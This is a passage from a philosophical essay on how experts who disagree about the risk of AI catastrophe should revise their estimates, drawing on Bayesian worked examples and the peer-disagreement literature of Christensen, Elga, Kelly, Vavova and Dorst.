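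The spread of estimates within each group is more useful evidence. The superforecasters' highest estimate of extinction risk was about 100 billion times their lowest, so they probably weren't copying one another or defending an agreed figure. But the group could still have expected its members to be sceptical without caring whether they said one in a thousand or one in a billion. Field's finding on AI welfare also counts against a purely social explanation of linked cruxes.

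All this evidence about motive is indirect. To test motive more directly, researchers could ask experts what shares they own, who funds them, how strongly they identify with a camp, and how their colleagues would react if they changed their minds. The surveys by AI Impacts, Field and LEAP concentrate on what experts believe about AI, but researchers could add these questions and see whether the answers predict how each person's estimate changes later, after allowing for that person's initial beliefs.

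### Selection followed by good reasoning

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Selection can fill a field with people who share a prior, and the difference between fields can then last for years even when everyone updates by Bayes' rule.

Suppose one student puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 24 percent and becomes a safety researcher, while another puts it at 0.13 percent and becomes an engineer at a chip company. Both then read the same ten findings. Five support catastrophe, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, and five count against it, each with a ratio of 1/3. The findings cancel out, so both students end where they began. If an alarming event with a likelihood ratio of 5 then occurs, the safety researcher rises to 61 percent and the engineer to 0.65 percent. Both have updated correctly, and their odds still differ by a factor of 243.

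Bias could produce the same two camps from a single starting point. Suppose both students begin at 2 percent, but each comes to want their own field to be right and counts unwelcome findings at half strength in log-odds. For the safety researcher, a reassuring finding then has a ratio of 1/√3 instead of 1/3. After the same ten findings, her odds have risen by a factor of

3⁵ / (√3)⁵ = 15.6

which takes her to 24 percent. His have fallen by the same factor, to 0.13 percent. A survey taken at that point could not tell this biased pair from the unbiased pair who started far apart.

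The pair's response to new findings could show whether they are biased. After one more finding in each direction, the unbiased pair would stay at 24 and 0.13 percent, while the biased pair would move to 36 and 0.08 percent. In the 2023 project, the gap between the camps shrank slightly in log-odds after eight weeks of argument, which fits the unbiased pair better. But many of the arguments were probably familiar, and repeating them would have moved even a biased pair very little.

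The two processes probably mix. A person's temperament or friends may influence their first impression, that impression may influence their choice of career, and the new job then determines whom they trust and what they read. Researchers could measure how much each stage adds by recording students' estimates before they choose a field and following them for several years. If the future safety researchers were already far more worried than their classmates, selection would account for most of the gap. If the gap opened only after they started work, it could come from their interests, their colleagues or the evidence they saw there, and the study would need the questions about motive to tell these apart.

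## Whether rational polarization entitles each camp to hold firm

Suppose such a study found that the future safety researchers and the future engineers had started with different views and had reasoned well ever since. Members of both camps might then decide that they could stop worrying about the disagreement. Their argument would go like this:

1. I reached my view by rational steps.
2. You reached yours by rational steps.
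3. A person may keep a view that they reached by rational steps.
4. So we may both keep our views, even though we disagree.

The models only partly support the first two premises, because they show that two people could end up far apart without making a mistake, but not that any actual pair did. An expert who learns that background beliefs can divide good reasoners still doesn't know whether her own background beliefs came from evidence or from her friends. And as Christensen points out in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, someone who badly misjudges the evidence and then responds correctly to one further fact will probably still hold an unreasonable belief.

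The third premise doesn't account for later evidence. A reasonable view may stop being reasonable in light of it, and learning that a well-informed person disagrees can be such evidence. Whether it counts as evidence depends on how the disagreement arose.

### What another person's number reveals

Suppose two experts share a 5 percent prior for catastrophe, and each then sees some private evidence. The concerned expert's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises her odds from 1/19 to 5/19, a credence of 21 percent. The sceptic's has a ratio of 1/5, which lowers his credence to 1 percent. When they exchange figures, each can divide the other's odds by the prior odds to find out how strong the other's evidence was. Putting everything together gives

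1/19 × 5 × 1/5 = 1/19

so both should return to 5 percent. This is the situation that Aumann's theorem covers, in which the experts know that they share a prior and trust each other's reasoning. Multiplying the two ratios also requires their evidence to be independent given the truth, which the theorem itself does not. An expert who held firm here would be ignoring evidence as strong as her own.

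Now suppose that 21 and 1 percent are the experts' priors, and that neither expert has any private evidence. The sceptic would have said 1 percent whether or not a catastrophe was coming, so his figure has a likelihood ratio of 1. The same is true of the concerned expert's 21 percent, so under Bayes' rule neither changes their estimate on learning the other's.

Real experts seldom know which of these situations they are in. Say the concerned expert thinks there is an even chance that the sceptic shares her 5 percent prior and has seen private evidence, and an even chance that he just started at 1 percent. Say also that private evidence points the right way five times out of six, which gives it the ratios of 5 and 1/5 used above. Then

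P(he says 1% | catastrophe) = 0.5 × 1/6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.58

P(he says 1% | no catastrophe) = 0.5 × 5/6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.92

The ratio is 0.64, so her estimate falls from 21 to 14 percent. If he is equally unsure about her, his estimate rises from 1 to 1.6 percent.

| Where the figures came from | Concerned expert, before and after | Sceptic, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Shared prior, private evidence | 21% → 5% | 1% → 5% |
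| Different priors, no private evidence | 21% → 21% | 1% → 1% |
| Even chance of either | 21% → 14% | 1% → 1.6% |

An expert can therefore keep her risk estimate unchanged only if she is certain that the other person's estimate reflects nothing she doesn't already know. AI experts can rarely be that certain, because although they have read many of the same papers, some have worked with unreleased models and others have spent years watching confident forecasts fail.

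Averaging two estimates doesn't properly account for the other person's evidence. The average of 21 and 1 percent is 11 percent, more than twice the right answer. If both experts had seen separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5, both would be at 21 percent before they talked and should be at 57 percent afterwards. Christensen similarly argues that someone who is 92 percent confident of a claim should become more confident on learning that an equally good judge is 91 percent confident, because the other judge has in effect checked her work.

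### When either person may have made a mistake

The case of different priors assumes that both experts have reasoned perfectly and know it. Philosophers who favour conciliation, which means moving towards the view of an equally well placed person who disagrees, drop that assumption. In Christensen's example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Neither has private evidence, since both have seen the same bill, but both should become much less confident because at least one of them has made a mistake and it could be either.

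Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that you should give a peer's judgement the same weight as your own. A peer is someone you would expect to be right as often as you are when you disagree. He imagines two friends who judge a series of horse races and never learn the results. Suppose one friend thinks she is 70 percent likely to be right whenever they disagree. After 20 disagreements, she would be about 95 percent confident that she had been right in most of them, and so would have evidence that she is the better judge. Elga thinks this is absurd, because all she has done is compare her friend's answers with her own.

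Christensen calls the principle behind this "Independence". When you decide how much someone's dissent should count, you may not rely on the reasoning that led to your own view of the disputed claim. A sceptic therefore can't argue that because catastrophe is very unlikely, people who expect it must be poor judges of AI and can be ignored.

Under Bayes' rule, a person who is sure of a claim should often trust a source less for denying it. The two approaches conflict because they make different assumptions about the reasoner. The agents in the Bayesian models never miscalculate, so they have no reason to set their own reasoning aside. Real people make mistakes, and they won't find an error by relying on the same reasoning that produced it.

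*Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers counterexamples to Independence and a revised version of it. Conciliation itself has had a largely negative reception, according to *More Hope for Conciliationism* (2025). One problem is that because many philosophers reject conciliation, someone who gives equal weight to peers must lower her confidence in the rule that tells her to do so, as Weatherson notes in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* (2013).

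### Whether the original evidence still counts

Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 20 percent. One person correctly arrives at 20 percent, and her peer carelessly arrives at 80. If both move to 50, the careful person has to move as far as the careless one. In another of his cases, two people who have both misread the same evidence start at 70 and 90 percent and meet at 80, but meeting there does not make 80 reasonable. In *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*, Kelly (2010) proposes instead that the right response depends on all the evidence the two people have, including the original evidence and each other's opinions.

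Christensen agrees that the careless person's final credence is unreasonable. He replies that conciliation is the correct response to only one piece of evidence, the disagreement, and is not supposed to correct every earlier mistake. The careful person responded well to the original evidence and then encountered a misleading opinion, and it is not irrational to take misleading evidence seriously.

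In his reply, he also distinguishes the two people from an onlooker. If a policymaker studied the evidence herself and arrived at 20 percent, one of the two would agree with her and the other wouldn't, so she should end up below 50 percent. The careful person can't count her own opinion as a second opinion in this way. The right conclusion to draw from the split among AI experts may therefore be different for an outsider than for either camp.

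Kelly's view gives neither camp much practical permission to hold firm, because it favours whichever camp read the evidence correctly and both think they did.

### When the other side is wrong about everything

Elga himself allows people to hold firm in many political disputes. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and about related questions, such as whether people have souls and whether rights are basic to ethics. Even setting aside her reasoning about abortion, Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions. She therefore doesn't expect Beth to be right as often as she is, and doesn't have to give Beth's opinion equal weight.

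The AI camps could make the same argument, since people who disagree about catastrophe tend to disagree about whether AI will have goals and whether anyone could switch it off. But the exemption seems too generous, because it gives people the most freedom to ignore critics who reject their whole outlook, even though a mistaken outlook is the error they would most need a critic to catch.

Christensen thinks Ann knows plenty about Beth that doesn't depend on their dispute, such as whether she is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. He distinguishes two rules. The first is that people should move toward the other person's view unless they have independent reason to think themselves the better judge. This leads to scepticism about everything, because if a stranger rejects all of your beliefs, you have no independent reason to think yourself the better judge. The second, which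 he prefers, is that people should move to the extent that they have strong independent reason to think the other person is an equally good judge. Under this rule, people gradually have less reason to move as the area of disagreement grows.

Under the rule he prefers, the AI camps should probably move somewhat toward each other. The participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration could summarise each other's arguments accurately, and both groups expected AI to outperform people at most mental work by 2100. This gave them a good deal of neutral ground on which to judge each other.

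Repeated disagreement can justify more confidence than a single disagreement does. Christensen imagines that 99 percent of almanacs are right 98 percent of the time, and the rest are right only 1 percent of the time. You have excellent reason to think yours is one of the good ones. If a stranger's almanac contradicts it on one yes-or-no question, your confidence in your almanac's answer should fall from 98 to about 60 percent. If the stranger's almanac contradicts yours on 17 unrelated questions in a row, it is almost certainly one of the bad ones, and you can trust yours again.

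A concerned researcher who has argued with a sceptic about 17 questions may have weaker grounds for the same conclusion than she thinks. One disagreement about how much safety tests miss can produce a dozen others, so her list may contain only one or two independent disagreements. The sceptic could also use the same list against her. She would need a reason from outside the dispute to trust her own judgement over the sceptic's.

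### More than one rational answer

Permissivism is the view that the same evidence can make more than one credence rational. The uniqueness thesis is the opposite view, that any body of evidence supports exactly one. If permissivism is true, it is easier to accept that both camps are rational, and each might also be entitled to hold firm. Kelly describes two people with the same evidence, one with a credence of 70 percent and the other slightly lower. Each has always regarded the other's credence as reasonable. He asks why meeting should require either of them to change their credence.

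An opponent can reply that this makes belief arbitrary. If the evidence permits both 1 and 21 percent, a person at 21 seems to have no better reason for her figure than for the other. A permissivist can answer that she will still prefer her own figure, because she uses it to judge how accurate each is likely to be. At 21 percent, she expects a squared error of 0.21 × 0.79, or about 0.17, and she expects that switching to 1 percent would raise it to about 0.21. Someone at 1 percent would likewise expect to lose accuracy by moving to 21, so each can regard the other as rational and still have no reason to switch.

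This answer works only if she has no doubts about how she arrived at 21 percent. It also doesn't address how wide the permitted range is. The estimates in Kelly's example differ only slightly, whereas AI experts' estimates range from under one in a million to near certainty. The most liberal Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the laws of probability, so they could call nearly every estimate in that range rational. But if the standard for rationality is that permissive, meeting it gives nobody much reason to be confident in their estimate.

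### Believing something because of where one studied

Oxford led G. A. Cohen to accept a distinction that Harvard students rejected. He could have predicted this, and he later found it disturbing. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) asks when such a discovery should lower a person's confidence. It can't always do so, because upbringing and education influence almost everything people believe.

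Vavova compares it with an experiment in which people read data on pet therapy and become convinced that it works. The researchers then reveal that they had subliminally primed half of the participants to read the data that way. A participant can't reasonably reply that pet therapy works and that she was therefore in the unprimed half. She has good reason, independent of the data, to think she may be mistaken. Vavova's rule is that people should revise their beliefs to the extent that they have such a reason. Lacking independent proof of their own reliability is not reason enough to revise, since nobody could supply such proof for all their beliefs at once.

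By this rule, Cohen should worry if he regarded Oxford and Harvard as equally good places to learn philosophy. Their students reached opposite conclusions from the same arguments, so something had misled at least one group, possibly his own. He could stop worrying if he learned, for example, that Harvard students were unusually prone to copy a charismatic teacher.

Permissivism doesn't remove the problem. Vavova reports that even Miriam Schoenfield, a permissivist who thinks the view usually protects people from this worry, makes an exception for Cohen because he may have violated his own standards. An AI expert might likewise discover that she may have violated hers, if she notices that she demands to see dangerous behaviour before believing in danger but accepts theoretical arguments for safety.

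Roger White, a critic of permissivism, argues that whatever is troubling about such influences comes from the disagreement they reveal. Vavova answers that if a dictator brainwashed an entire population, leaving no dissenters, its members would still have reason to doubt their beliefs if they found out. This matters for AI experts whose colleagues all agree with them. A safety researcher who would have become a sceptic at a chip company should ask whether she has grounds, apart from her views on AI risk, for thinking her own workplace better at finding the truth. Access to stronger evidence at her workplace would be one such ground, and the chip company's financial interests would be another. Her own employer's dependence on donors who worry about AI risk is a reason to doubt that her workplace is better.

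### What a thinker owes in each case

How people should respond to a disagreement depends partly on which mechanism produced it. If it came from a background belief, they should examine that belief. In the patched-deception example, a laboratory's report raised one expert's estimate from 20 to 31 percent and lowered another's from 1 to 0.6 percent. They reacted differently because the first gave 90 percent to K, the claim that tests miss many problems like the ones they find, and the second gave it 10 percent. Suppose they consider each other equally good judges of testing and both settle on 50 percent for K. The report then has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, and they end up at 22 and 1.1 percent. Compromising on K removes the polarization but leaves the disagreement they had before the report.

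If the disagreement came from distrust, the camps should ask what that distrust is based on. Begby (2022), in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, argues that people can polarize by responding in generally rational ways to patterns of agreement and disagreement. Independence is stricter, because it bars people from using the disputed question to judge each other's honesty. Jill, the scientist, did this when she discounted Ian's results because his opinion was far from hers. She may go on discounting them if they have failed to replicate. Without a reason of that kind, she should accept his data in full, which would have taken her from 30 percent to 68 percent instead of 45.

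People who read selectively have a duty to exchange evidence. If someone who has sensibly skipped some papers meets a person who has read them, the reader's opinion is a clue to what the papers contain. Her situation is then close to the case of private evidence, where holding firm was a mistake. Her best remedy is to ask about the papers' findings, because the reader's opinion also depends on his prior.

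### Dorst's polarized agents

The strongest argument for holding firm is based on ambiguous evidence. Dorst describes Haley and Thomas, who do word searches and end up nearly certain of opposite answers about whether most of the coins landed heads. He says neither needs to revise their opinion when they meet, because each had predicted what the other would think. He says the same about himself and an old friend who disagrees with him about guns.

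In a footnote he concedes that the disagreement would vanish if both people knew they had been rational and knew each other's exact opinions. If Haley were sure she had responded rationally, she could tell from her own credence how each coin had landed, and Thomas could do the same from his. They hold firm because they are unsure they responded rationally, which is an odd basis for near certainty.

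Sharing their clearest evidence would do little to reduce Haley and Thomas's disagreement. Suppose that 50 of 100 coins landed heads, and that each of them found words for half of the coins that gave them a solvable string. Haley expects about 58 heads and Thomas about 42. If they exchange lists of the words they found, she learns that 25 coins certainly landed tails. But for each of the remaining 75 coins, his failure to find a word is evidence of heads. Her expected total falls only to 57.5 and his rises to 42.5, and she remains almost certain that most landed heads.

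Haley could predict her final confidence regardless of how the coins landed, so it is no sign that she is right. By Vavova's rule, she has a good independent reason to distrust it. Even if she can't tell which of her credences about individual coins are too high, she could lower her confidence in the total, which is the belief she had reason to doubt from the start.

### Rational, entitled to stay, entitled to act

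The argument for holding firm treats three claims as one: that the other side is not irrational, that I may keep my credence, and that I may act on it alone. The models directly support only the first, which doesn't imply the second. The two experts with private evidence were both rational at 21 and 1 percent, yet both still had to revise their credences. Nor does the second claim imply the first, since a person may be entitled to keep her credence because the other side has reasoned badly.

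Dorst has another reason to want the first verdict to be true. He argues that it is incoherent to believe both that guns make people less safe and that this belief is irrational. If foreseeable drift were always irrational, people who had drifted would have to give up their convictions or insist that only their opponents had drifted irrationally. The threat of incoherence makes a rational account attractive, but it isn't evidence that anyone's drift was rational, and people could also remove the incoherence by giving up some confidence.

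There is a middle course between keeping a belief and giving it up. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant influence is worrying but doesn't justify abandoning the belief. The worry can still be a practical reason to address it. For example, a researcher concerned about AI catastrophe might spend a month working with sceptical forecasters without first lowering her estimate of the risk.

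Acting alone needs a separate justification, because it exposes other people to one person's mistakes. Suppose that releasing a certain AI model would be a disaster, and that each of ten laboratories has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If any of them can release it and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If at least six had to agree, the chance of release would be about 1 in 7,000. The same arithmetic applies to people in the concerned camp who are each considering a drastic step to stop AI. In both cases, whoever acts is likely to be the one whose estimate is furthest from everyone else's.

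People who keep different credences can still act together. Suppose a precaution would cost each expert 0.5 units and save each of them 10 if a catastrophe would otherwise happen. The concerned expert, whose credence in catastrophe is 21 percent, expects to gain 1.6 units from it. The sceptic, whose credence is 1 percent, expects to lose 0.4. If the concerned expert pays the sceptic 1 unit to take part, each expects to gain 0.6.
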